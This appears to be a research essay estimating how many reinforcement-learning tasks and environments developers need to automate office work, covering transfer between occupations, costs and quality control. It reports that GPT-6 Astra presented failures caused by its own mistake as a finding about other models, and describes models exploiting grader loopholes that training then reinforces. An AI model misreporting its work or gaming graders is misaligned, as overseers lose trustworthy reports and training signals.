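The four answers differ by a factor of about two for a target success rate of 50%, but by a factor of 200,000 for a target of 90%. The floor estimated from these experiments is 0.10, plus or minus 0.03. At the upper end of that range, no number of environments would raise the success rate above 88%.

The floor of 0.10 reflects particular small models, test problems and graders, so it is surely not a permanent limit on AI. A stronger model would probably have a lower floor. But nobody has measured the floor for office work, and any estimate of how many environments are needed for 90% or 99% reliability depends mostly on it.

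Suppose practice in 10 workplaces brings a model to 30% in one occupation. Without a floor, reaching 70% would take about 160 workplaces with an exponent of 0.44, or about 580 with an exponent of 0.3. Across the 894 occupations in the RL Feasibility Index, that would be about 140,000 or 520,000 environments, respectively. Both totals assume that practice in one occupation doesn't improve performance in any other, which is almost certainly too pessimistic.

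## Whether training for one job carries over to another

The totals of 140,000 and 520,000 environments in the previous section assume that training for one occupation doesn't help with any other. If it does help, a developer could cover later occupations with much less training material than the first. This assumption can change the total more than any other input to an estimate based on counting occupations, but the published measurements of how well training carries over come from fairly small models and a handful of environments.

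### A simple model of transfer

Let s be the share of one occupation's training needs that training for another occupation has already met. O\*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, so if each listed task takes 100 training tasks, an occupation would need 2,000 training tasks. If s is 0.5 between bookkeeping and payroll, a model that has trained for bookkeeping would need 1,000 more training tasks for payroll.

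Suppose a developer wants to cover 500 office occupations. If s is 0, they need 2,000 training tasks for each occupation, or 1 million in total. If s is 1, the 2,000 tasks for the first occupation are enough for all of them. These totals differ by a factor of 500, compared with a factor of 200 between the two extreme answers in the earlier payroll example (50 and 10,000 training tasks).

Between these extremes, the total depends on how the overlaps add up. One possibility is that all office jobs share the same core, such as reading email and using spreadsheets. The first occupation teaches the core, and every later one still needs the remaining 1 − s, however many came before it:

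total = 2,000 × (1 + 499 × (1 − s))

The other possibility is that occupations overlap in different places, so each one the model has trained for meets a share s of whatever is still missing. The second occupation then needs 1 − s of the full amount, the third needs (1 − s)², and so on. These add up to:

total = 2,000 × (1 − (1 − s)^500) ÷ s

| Transfer (s) | Training tasks if all jobs share one core | Training tasks if overlaps accumulate |
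|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 900,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 501,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 102,000 | 2,200 |

At an s of 0.1, the two assumptions give totals that differ by a factor of 45. Determining the total therefore requires measuring both transfer between pairs of occupations and how much the hundredth occupation adds once a model has trained for 99 others.

The accumulating version is surely too optimistic, because at an s of 0.1 it implies that the hundredth occupation needs less than one training task. Most occupations probably involve some work that no other occupation does. If this work accounts for just 2% of each occupation's training needs, and transfer between any two occupations is still 0.1, the total rises from 20,000 tasks to about 39,000. If it accounts for 10%, the total is about 116,000, of which 100,000 are for the unshared work. With many occupations,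 the total depends mainly on how much of each occupation's training is unique to it.

### The optimistic case

Barnett and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning currently produces models whose performance drops quickly outside the settings they trained in. They expect this to change once developers train on thousands of varied environments, by analogy with GPT-3. Before GPT-3, developers pretrained a language model and then trained it again for each narrow task. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and it often outperformed the specialized models.

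In the simple model, they expect s to start low and rise as training becomes more varied. Suppose each of the first 50 occupations needs the full 2,000 tasks, and each of the other 450 needs only 5% of that. The total is 145,000 tasks. If the drop to 5% comes only after 250 occupations, the total is 525,000. Even if they are right that s will rise, the amount of data needed depends heavily on when it does.

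The analogy to GPT-3 is suggestive, but Barnett and colleagues offer no measurements to support it, and their company sells training tasks. GPT-3's text came from a huge number of people writing about nearly everything, whereas a small number of companies build most training environments, often from similar templates. Thousands of environments may therefore be much less varied than one would expect from their number.

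Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which models rebuild existing software. This would give models a great deal of practice, but all of it in programming. They doubt that the resulting models would be competent at high-level management, or at planning outside narrow software domains, so even a very large amount of training in one field might not carry over to some kinds of office work.

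### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it odd to be optimistic about this kind of training while also expecting general AI soon. He argues that there is little point in having models practice web browsing and Excel beforehand if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that general AI is not close if they won't. He notes that people don't need to practice on every program they might use.

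One of Patel's examples is a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem and that a developer could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes a human worker valuable. It wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

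He considers the objection that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but argues that most jobs depend on company-specific skills, which models have no efficient way to acquire.

Learning how each employer works could take far more tasks than learning the occupations. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 500 office occupations exists at 10,000 employers, and a model needs only 20 practice tasks per occupation at each employer to learn its files and habits. That would take 100 million tasks, a hundred times as many as the occupations would need with no transfer at all. A model can learn some of this without training, by reading a company's documents. But a developer could train on every occupation and still leave out most of what workers know.

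Patel also argues that AI companies' behavior shows they expect poor transfer. Some people defend the current training as a way to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn better. But an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, which companies are teaching models anyway. The simplest explanation may be that customers will pay for that skill now. Barber and Denain also expect companies to keep spending far more on computing than on environments, so even a company that expects good transfer might buy environments as a fairly cheap hedge.

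### Does either half of the dilemma hold?

The first half treats learning on the job as something models either can or can't do, but elsewhere in the same essay, Patel predicts that it will arrive gradually, with each new method partly succeeding. If so, training on common skills will remain useful for years. A model that learns slowly from experience benefits from starting with most of what it needs, just as a person benefits from studying accounting before joining a firm.

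The second half overlooks that a company might automate many jobs without a model that learns on the job. It could identify valuable skills its models lack, build environments for them, add these to the next training run, and keep repeating this. This would be much less efficient than the way a person learns, but one trained model can serve every customer. Patel defines general AI as roughly the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. By that definition, a process that covered enough jobs would count as general AI, so he needs to show that it would fail.

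His best evidence that it would fail is the macrophage example. The process works for skills that many employers need, because many customers share the cost of each environment, but it works badly for a task that exists in one laboratory. How far it could go depends on how much work is that specialized, which neither O\*NET nor any of the test sets described earlier measures.

A different reply is that rehearsing many skills may teach a model how to learn. If so, the training could be useful even if the goal is a model that learns on the job. Researchers could test this by giving the same unfamiliar job to models trained on different numbers of environments and comparing how quickly they improve with experience. The experiments in the previous section measure how well a model does on unseen tasks, not how much it improves as it practices them.

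Frequent retraining could also blur the distinction. Patel returned to the subject in a September 2026 discussion with the researchers Beren Millidge of Zyphra, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's account of the discussion for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, O'Neill said that every five hours Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model on an internal benchmark and deploys it only if it has improved.

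Doing the same for a single company or a single task is harder. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates based on worked examples, a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters much less, so it preserves those abilities better but can add little new knowledge. Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep returning to pretraining.

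The three expect the time between model releases to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, and eventually an hour. A model updated every Monday by ordinary training on the previous week's work would be close to one that learns on the job. The forgetting that O'Neill described is the main obstacle.

### Whether progress has come from better data

Patel's essay quotes an earlier one by Millidge, who argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. When models improve on a test, Millidge wrote, part of the explanation is the billions of dollars that companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers for exactly those abilities. He called this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". (Expert systems were programs, popular in the 1980s, in which engineers wrote down specialists' rules by hand.)

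The need for so much expert effort moved Millidge slightly toward expecting general AI later, because it suggests that models lack some essential ability to learn. He also thought that covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. If he is right, rising scores in law and finance are weak evidence of transfer, because the companies may have bought data for those fields.

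Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested a version of the claim. They trained small models using different combinations of public model-building methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored the models on 10 fairly easy tests. At their largest computing budget, 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better text reduced the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, and data accounts for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

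The result supports Millidge, but only for small-scale pretraining. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality material. They also note that their measure doesn't capture how better designs made very large training runs possible.

Better data can still improve many abilities at once. The text collections in the experiment improved mainly because they grew and their compilers got better at extracting and filtering web pages, not because anyone wrote material for one of the 10 tests. Millidge's pessimism applies to data that experts write for one particular skill. How much of the recent progress came from each kind of data is not public.

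By September 2026, Millidge sounded more optimistic about transfer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at anything people put into an environment, but a persistent gap between simulation and reality keeps it from becoming good at anything else. He thought this was unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some broader generalization in practice. Schulman and O'Neill were more guarded. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model astonishes people, then starts to feel dumb after about a month as they run into its weaker areas and poor judgment. O'Neill wondered how far current methods are from the best possible learner.

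Millidge also said that much of a model's improvement now comes from mid-training. According to 张, he estimated that synthetic reasoning data brings a model about 80% of the way to its final performance before reinforcement learning starts. If that is right, much of what carries over between jobs may come from mid-training. Studies that add reinforcement learning to an older model may also then underestimate how well a current model would handle an unfamiliar job.

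### Measured transfer between kinds of reasoning

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer between six kinds of problem:

- math
- programming
- science
- logic puzzles
- simulation, which means predicting what a program will output, or which input it received, without running it
- questions about tables

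Researchers trained some Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems of one kind and others on all 18,000 problems together. They then tested each model on every kind of problem.

Math, programming and science scores improved readily even when the model trained on other kinds of problems, but logic, simulation and table scores improved meaningfully only when it trained on problems of the same kind. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes.

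Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Math, programming and science are common in pretraining text, so training on almost any reasoning task can help a model use what it learned from that text. The other three are rarer, and a model apparently has to be trained on them directly. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning often redirects existing knowledge, and it means s varies by job. It can be high for a job people have written about at length and near zero for one they have written little about.

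The result for tables is discouraging for office work, since reading tables is a large part of many office jobs. But the newest models were trained on far more text and synthetic data than Qwen2.5, so they are presumably familiar with more subjects.

The same study found that removing problems that were too easy or apparently impossible improved results on the kind of problem the model trained on but reduced transfer to other kinds. Environment builders routinely select tasks by pass rate, as described earlier, so they may be losing some transfer without noticing.

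### Measured transfer between environments

Office work usually takes many steps with tools, so tests of transfer between environments are more relevant than tests on single questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online store; SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; ALFWorld, where it does household chores described in text; and BabyAI, a simple grid world.

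Their scores allow a rough estimate of s:

transfer from A to B = gain on B after training on A ÷ gain on B after training on B

For example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.6% on WebShop before any of this training. Training on WebShop raised the score by 57.9 points, while training on SearchQA raised it by 18.5 points, so the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop is 32%. The next table gives the result for every pair.

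| Trained on | Tested on WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 100% | 14% | 15% | −4% | 56% |
| SearchQA | 32% | 100% | 3% | −15% | 61% |
| TextCraft | 17% | 7% | 100% | 8% | 50% |
| ALFWorld | 10% | −11% | 5% | 100% | 27% |
| BabyAI | −32% | −12% | 12% | 2% | 100% |

The 20 transfers between different environments average 12%, but only 3% without the BabyAI column, where the model started at 67% and had little left to gain. Some transfers are negative. For example, training on BabyAI, a grid world, lowered the score on WebShop, a shopping environment, from 28.6% to 10.3%.

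Transfer was far better between tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into an easy and a hard set. On WebShop's hard tasks, training on the easy set raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 60 points, or 94% of the 64 points gained by training on the hard set itself. The same ratio was 93% in ALFWorld, 94% in BabyAI, 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA.

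How well training for one office job carries over to another probably depends on what the jobs have in common. The jobs of a payroll clerk and a billing clerk who use the same accounting software may be like easy and hard tasks in one environment. Those of a payroll clerk and an architect are more like two separate environments, such as WebShop and BabyAI. Xi and colleagues found that transfer weakened when the background knowledge, the form of the information or the available actions changed. A list of the software and documents people use may therefore be a better guide to training needs than a list of occupations.

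The share of the gain that transfers can overstate the share of training tasks saved, because the first points of improvement often take the fewest tasks. If a model normally gets the first 12% of its gain from the first 2% of its tasks, a transfer of 12% saves only 2% of the tasks. But earlier practice could also help a model learn a new environment faster without raising its starting score, and this measure would miss that.

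If we take the 12% figure at face value, the simple model gives 880,000 training tasks for the 500 occupations when they all share one core, and 17,000 when the overlaps accumulate. To choose between these estimates, we would need to measure how the number of new tasks needed per occupation falls as occupations are added. The experiments with growing collections of environments come closest to measuring this, but their results differ. Tool-use scores were still rising at nearly 2,000 environments, while scores on visual games fell after 60.

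Xi and colleagues found that a model could train in several environments one after another, improving in each new one while losing little in the earlier ones. Training in several at once gave a better balance across them. Both results suggest that a developer can keep adding jobs to a model without ruining its performance on earlier ones, but they don't show that later jobs need fewer training tasks.

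### Choosing tasks that transfer

If training in some environments carries over better than training in others, a developer who chooses well could need fewer of them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared environments and identified two properties that are important for transfer: how much information the model has to take in at each step, and how much planning the task requires. An office environment with long email threads and a project that takes many steps would rate high on both, unlike a form with three fields.

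One founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Another interviewee thought demand for math tasks might be shrinking. These are individual opinions, and a founder who sells environments for office work has reason to say that math isn't enough.

The remark about math is compatible with the results of Cheng, Hao and colleagues, whose models improved at programming and science after training on other subjects. Their tests consisted of self-contained problems. Training on math problems could easily help with science questions and still do little for office work, because it gives a model no practice in finding a file, using an unfamiliar menu or recovering after a tool fails.

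One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble each other and draw on common skills. This makes sense for building competence in one line of work, since training transfers best between closely related tasks. But a developer who wants to cover many occupations and adds only similar tasks would leave out work that is unlike the rest.

### How far broad training has reached

All these experiments used small models and narrow training. The largest AI companies train on a much broader mixture, so their models' performance on real jobs gives some idea of what broad training achieves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people.

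In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, and a person who handed in the same work would have had to revise it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than as a result of its own mistake. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but it still produced a chart too cluttered to use.

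We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning works best where a grader can check the result. But the test can't separate transfer from direct practice, because the companies don't publish what they train on. If their training included many tasks like these, 65% overstates how well the models handle unfamiliar work.

The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index covers different fields, including architecture, 3D design, video and audio. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects acceptably, almost double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. These figures are lower than Epoch AI's partly because a project counts only if the whole result is acceptable. Failures therefore compound within a project, as they do across the tasks of a whole job. If a project had 20 independent requirements, a model would have to meet each one 98% of the time to succeed on two thirds of such projects.

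Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The organization now partly automates that step in its daily work. The task is clearly defined and easy to check, so success at it is little evidence of whether AI will be able to do the harder tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an Epoch AI employee. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, so a model can lead in general capability and still fall short in a particular workplace.

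## What it costs to make the tasks, by experts and by machine

If training carries over between jobs as weakly as the experiments with small models suggest, developers will need tasks for a large share of the economy's work. The cost of making them depends on how many hours experts spend on each task and how much of the work can be automated. Prices range from 18 cents for a machine-generated task to $20,000 for an elaborate software project.

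### What developers pay

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and that price comes up mainly for especially complex software engineering tasks.

Environments are a separate expense, and more faithful replicas cost more. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that a website replica often cost about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program. If each environment holds 200 tasks, the website replica adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack replica adds $1,500.

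Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, which is about what a vendor would need to charge to make up for losing three or four other customers. A vendor that sells the same task to several labs can therefore charge each one far less than the task cost to build. If five labs each pay $1,000, the vendor can spend almost $5,000 on the task, which may help explain how Mechanize can afford a week of an engineer's time per task.

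Chinese prices are in a similar range. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the business site 虎嗅网, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for an item that includes traces of real user behavior. A complete record of how someone did a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These items don't necessarily come with a grader, so the prices are only roughly comparable.

### The argument from computing costs

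In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize argued that developers should pay more for tasks because cheap ones waste expensive computing. They valued the computing at $15 per million output tokens, the price customers paid to use the model Grok 4. A lab gives up roughly that much revenue when it uses its chips for training instead of serving customers.

A rollout of 500,000 tokens then costs $7.50, and a group of 64 rollouts costs $480. Mechanize assumes each task is used five times, which brings the total to $2,400 per task.

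The 500,000-token figure was a projection. In their experience, rollouts on the most advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, using a task five times cost $480, so they thought spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient. They predicted that within about a year, labs would be paying a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models.

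They reason that data and computing are complements, so skimping on one wastes the other. In their comparison, spending $100 on a task and $2,400 on the computing to train on it is like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. But good tires cost perhaps 1% of the price of a Ferrari, so the comparison doesn't support spending similar amounts on data and computing.

A simple formula shows what is missing. Suppose the benefit of training depends on the two kinds of spending like this:

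benefit = constant × (computing)^a × (task spending)^b

For a fixed budget, the best ratio of task spending to computing spending is b ÷ a. If a 10% increase in task spending helps as much as a 10% increase in computing, spending on the two should be equal. If it helps only a tenth as much, a lab should spend $240 on tasks for every $2,400 on computing. Erdil and colleagues do not measure this ratio, and their company benefits if labs believe it is high.

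The $2,400 figure is plausible, though probably somewhat high as a cost. In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion active parameters used 1.28 × 10²⁰ operations per task, across 320 rollouts. On Nvidia H100 chips at $2.50 an hour, running at 5% to 20% of their maximum speed, this would cost between $450 and $1,800. A larger model would cost more.

### A lower estimate of computing per task

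Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument with smaller numbers in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thinks developers could reasonably spend the same order of magnitude on making a task, which he loosely calls an "environment", as on the computing used to train on it. For a hard programming task, he estimates that this computing would cost $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each.

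Mechanize's figure of 320 attempts is well within Greenblatt's range, but Mechanize puts the cost of each attempt at $7.50, while Greenblatt puts it at $1 at most. He attributes part of the gap to the markup in the price customers pay, which he thinks could easily be a factor of three. Removing a threefold markup would lower Mechanize's figure to $2.50 per attempt, or $5 per million tokens.

The rest of the gap comes from the length of the attempts. At $5 per million tokens, Greenblatt's $0.10 to $1 buys 20,000 to 200,000 tokens. He expects companies to train on many smaller tasks and to use fairly little reasoning on most of them. Much of the gap disappears for the hardest programming tasks, where an attempt can use millions of tokens.

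They also disagree about how closely spending on tasks will follow spending on computing. Greenblatt expects companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing for reinforcement learning, because they already have an industrial process for buying more chips and nothing comparable for tasks. He thought Mechanize's forecast of the average cost per task was too high by a factor of 10 or more, although he expected some high-quality tasks to cost that much.

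Even so, the sums Greenblatt has in mind are large. In an essay for Redwood Research, he calculates that a company spending 5% of a $20 billion budget on environments would have $1 billion, enough for 10 million at $100 each (about an hour of a software engineer's time), 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He adds that builders would often make many similar environments at once, so $100 each could mean $10,000 for a batch of 100. In the scaling experiments, however, models learned less from variants of one environment than from new environments.

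### Whether prices rose as forecast

The year covered by Mechanize's forecast ended in August 2026. The closest systematic evidence is from about six months earlier, when prices usually ranged up to $2,000 per task. The Chinese prices from November are no higher. Typical prices therefore seem to have stayed below "a few thousand dollars", and Greenblatt's expectation of a few hundred dollars or less was probably closer for the average task. But neither source covers what the leading American labs paid for tasks to train their flagship models after August, so the forecast might have come true for those.

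Erdil and colleagues also predicted that labs would favor quality over quantity, and that builders would rely on full-time experts instead of large numbers of low-paid contractors. Some evidence supports both predictions. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that the data company Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time. It also reports that some model companies in China test a supplier's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

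Contract work continues, however. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, so many of them presumably work only an hour or two a day.

### Totals for the whole economy

The count of occupations gave 1.06 million training tasks at 100 per listed task and 10.6 million at 1,000. The table shows the cost of building each number of tasks and the labor required, with a working assumption of 10 hours per training task and a high case of 40 hours, based on Mechanize's figure of one week.

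| | 1.06 million tasks | 10.6 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $200 per task | $0.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Cost at $2,000 per task | $2.1 billion | $21 billion |
| Building labor at 10 hours per task | 5,300 work-years | 53,000 work-years |
| Building labor at 40 hours per task | 21,000 work-years | 210,000 work-years |

Advertised pay gives a rough check on the 10-hour figure. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates from $170 to $400 an hour for specialists. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue. If other vendors do the same, a $2,000 task leaves about $1,330 for experts, enough for three to eight hours at those rates. The $2,000 price covers 10 hours only if the experts earn less than about $130 an hour or several buyers share the cost.

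Tasks also take longer to build as models improve. *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025), by Mercor's chief executive, describes a team of 100 people who looked for tasks that a leading model failed. At first all of them could find some. Six months later only 20 could, until the company gave the model more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person over ten hours. Having a second expert solve such a task to prove that it is possible would add more than ten hours of work.

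The table leaves out environments that developers buy separately, which could cost more than the tasks. The scaling experiments suggest that training might need 140,000 to 520,000 workplaces if nothing carries over between occupations. These would cost $2.8 billion to $10 billion at $20,000 each, or $42 billion to $156 billion at $300,000 each. Even modest transfer between occupations would save a lot of money.

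EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a much smaller example, published by Mercor, in which specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million.

The test is the same size as Mercor's APEX-Agents, which covers three professions. If it is the same test and the training tasks covered the same professions, the model trained on about 640 tasks per profession and still failed almost three quarters of the time. The lower total in the table assumes about 2,000 tasks per occupation, and this result does not suggest that figure is too high.

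### Comparison with what the industry spends

The data company Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, and by June was taking in money at a rate of $2 billion a year. These figures come from The Information, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Surge AI, another data company, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to 虎嗅网. If Surge hasn't shrunk, the two together take in more than $3 billion a year, though some of this pays for testing models and rating their answers.

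At that rate, the lower count of tasks would cost less than one year of the two companies' revenue, even at $2,000 per task. The higher count would cost six or seven years of their revenue at that price, or about eight months of it at $200 per task.

Mercor's contractors could also supply a lot of the labor. If they earn $100 an hour on average, $4 million a day pays for 40,000 hours of work a day, or about 7,300 work-years each year. If they did nothing else and each task took 10 hours, they could build 1.06 million tasks in nine months and 10.6 million in a little over seven years.

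Chinese companies spend less. EconoTimes, citing Forbes, reports that the six largest Chinese labs pay American data-labeling firms about $500 million a year. 虎嗅网 puts China's core budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million. The Forbes figure may be higher because it includes simpler kinds of labeling.

Computing budgets are far larger. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. The lower count at $2,000 per task would cost 11% of that, while the higher count would cost slightly more than all of it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made $496.7 billion in capital investments in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*. In the third quarter they spent $2.2 billion a day, so a million tasks at the top of the usual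 price range would cost about as much as one day's investment. (The total also includes data centers for purposes other than AI.)

Developers also have to pay for the computing to train on the tasks they buy. At the $450 to $1,800 per task calculated above, training on 10.6 million tasks five times each would cost $4.8 billion to $19 billion, similar to the cost of buying the tasks.

The largest companies could therefore afford the lower count easily and the higher count with some effort. If they aren't buying tasks on that scale, they may expect too little benefit, or they may be unable to get enough good tasks.

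### Why quality control limits growth

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said the company's revenue was limited by how hard it was to make more tasks at the required quality. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. If so, the 30,000 it pays on a given day are fewer than 1% of them, although many of the others may not be suitable.

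The graders are the hardest part to get right. Suppose a flaw in a grader lets a model get full marks without doing the work, and the model exploits it in 1% of attempts. A person who tests the task with one model attempt has a 1% chance of noticing the flaw. Over 320 training attempts, the model has a 96% chance of exploiting it at least once. If an attempt that exploits the flaw is the only success in a group of 64, the GRPO formula gives it a weight of 7.9, so training strongly reinforces the cheating.

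Interviewees gave examples of loopholes, such as a model searching for a published solution or looking at later versions of a project's files, where a programmer has already fixed the bug. A builder has to find and close these loopholes, then test again, often many times. One lab researcher complained that many environments are useless because builders have AI quickly write a buggy copy of a website.

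Even carefully reviewed tasks can have serious faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that people had checked by hand, after examining 138 of its problems. 虎嗅网 reports that 59.4% of those 138 had substantial defects. The share in the whole set may be lower if OpenAI chose problems that already looked suspicious.

Contractors may also cut corners. A researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain worried about how to stop them from having a language model write the tasks, which would leave the lab paying an expert's price for synthetic data. 虎嗅网 describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the pay was only 1.5 to 3 yuan (about 20 to 45 cents) per item. The first 5% of the items were done carefully and the rest were padding, so a buyer who checked only the first delivery would have found nothing wrong.

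More reviewers would help, but they need the same scarce combination of skills as good task writers. They have to know the field and have enough experience with the latest models to judge which tasks are hard for those models and how the models might cheat. Some of the checking is probably automated already. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, but he doesn't say how much of the spending on models goes to quality control.

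### Copying existing software

Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which a model recreates an existing program from its specification. The simplest targets are small command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption methods. The developer can grade a copy by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Because the original gives the right answer for any input, extra tests cost almost nothing and no expert has to judge the result.

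Barnett and colleagues want to extend this to websites, professional software and games, with some assignments that would take a person months. They argue that such assignments would teach models to follow long instructions precisely, notice and fix their own mistakes, and keep working when the result only looks finished. Many jobs require these skills, and current models often struggle with them.

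Grading is harder for these larger programs. A website's behavior can depend on timing and the order of clicks, and someone has to decide which differences from the original matter. If only a perfect copy counts as success, nearly every early attempt at a large program will fail, and the model will learn nothing from those failures. Partial credit for each test passed would help, but the model might then learn to pass only the easy tests.

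The developer must also prevent the model from accessing the original program. This may not be enough for popular open-source software, because the model may have memorized the code during pretraining. Comparing behavior also doesn't show whether the code is well organized. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, but some reflect better engineering decisions.

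A related method takes tasks from the history of software projects. SemiAnalysis describes SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 projects. A language model works out how to install each project, and software then runs its tests. At least one test must fail before the programmer's change, all the failing tests must pass after it, and the change must not break anything that worked before. Only 21,336 tasks, or 4.7%, met all the requirements.

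Another system, SWE-smith, avoids this low yield by adding bugs to working code and keeping the ones that make at least one test fail. SemiAnalysis expects AI labs to combine the two methods and believes some companies have bought failed startups partly for their private code.

Both methods depend on the tests that programmers write as part of their normal work. Few other occupations produce anything similar, so these methods mostly add cheap tasks in programming, where models already have plenty.

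### Generated environments and tasks

A language model can also write environments and tasks from scratch. He et al. used a 32-billion-parameter model to compare several ways of doing this. Generating an environment cost about $4.10, a task $0.18 and a rollout $0.02.

A website replica costs almost 5,000 times as much as one of these generated environments, but the generated ones were for math problems solved with a Python tool, so they didn't need realistic pages, customers or orders.

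He and colleagues express the value of synthetic data as a discount, κ, in this formula:

effective amount = real amount + κ × synthetic amount

To estimate κ, they trained a model on equal amounts of real and synthetic data, then used their scaling curves to work out how much real data alone would have given the same success rate. For environments, κ was 0.71, so 100 real and 100 synthetic environments were equivalent to 171 real ones.

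They also increased the proportion of synthetic data. Success first rose above the level reached with real data alone, then fell. They define collapse as the point where success is 5% below that level.

| | Cost of one synthetic unit | Value compared with a real one (κ) | Synthetic units per real one at the peak | Synthetic units per real one at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | $4.10 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
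| Tasks | $0.18 | 0.54 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Rollouts | $0.02 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The best result came with about one synthetic task for each real one. A developer who used 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task would do slightly worse than with the real tasks alone.

He and his colleagues explain the order by how much outside checking each kind of data gets. A synthetic environment is a program, so errors show up when it runs. A task can have a working grader and still be unrealistic or much too easy. The model's own rollouts repeat and reinforce its habits.

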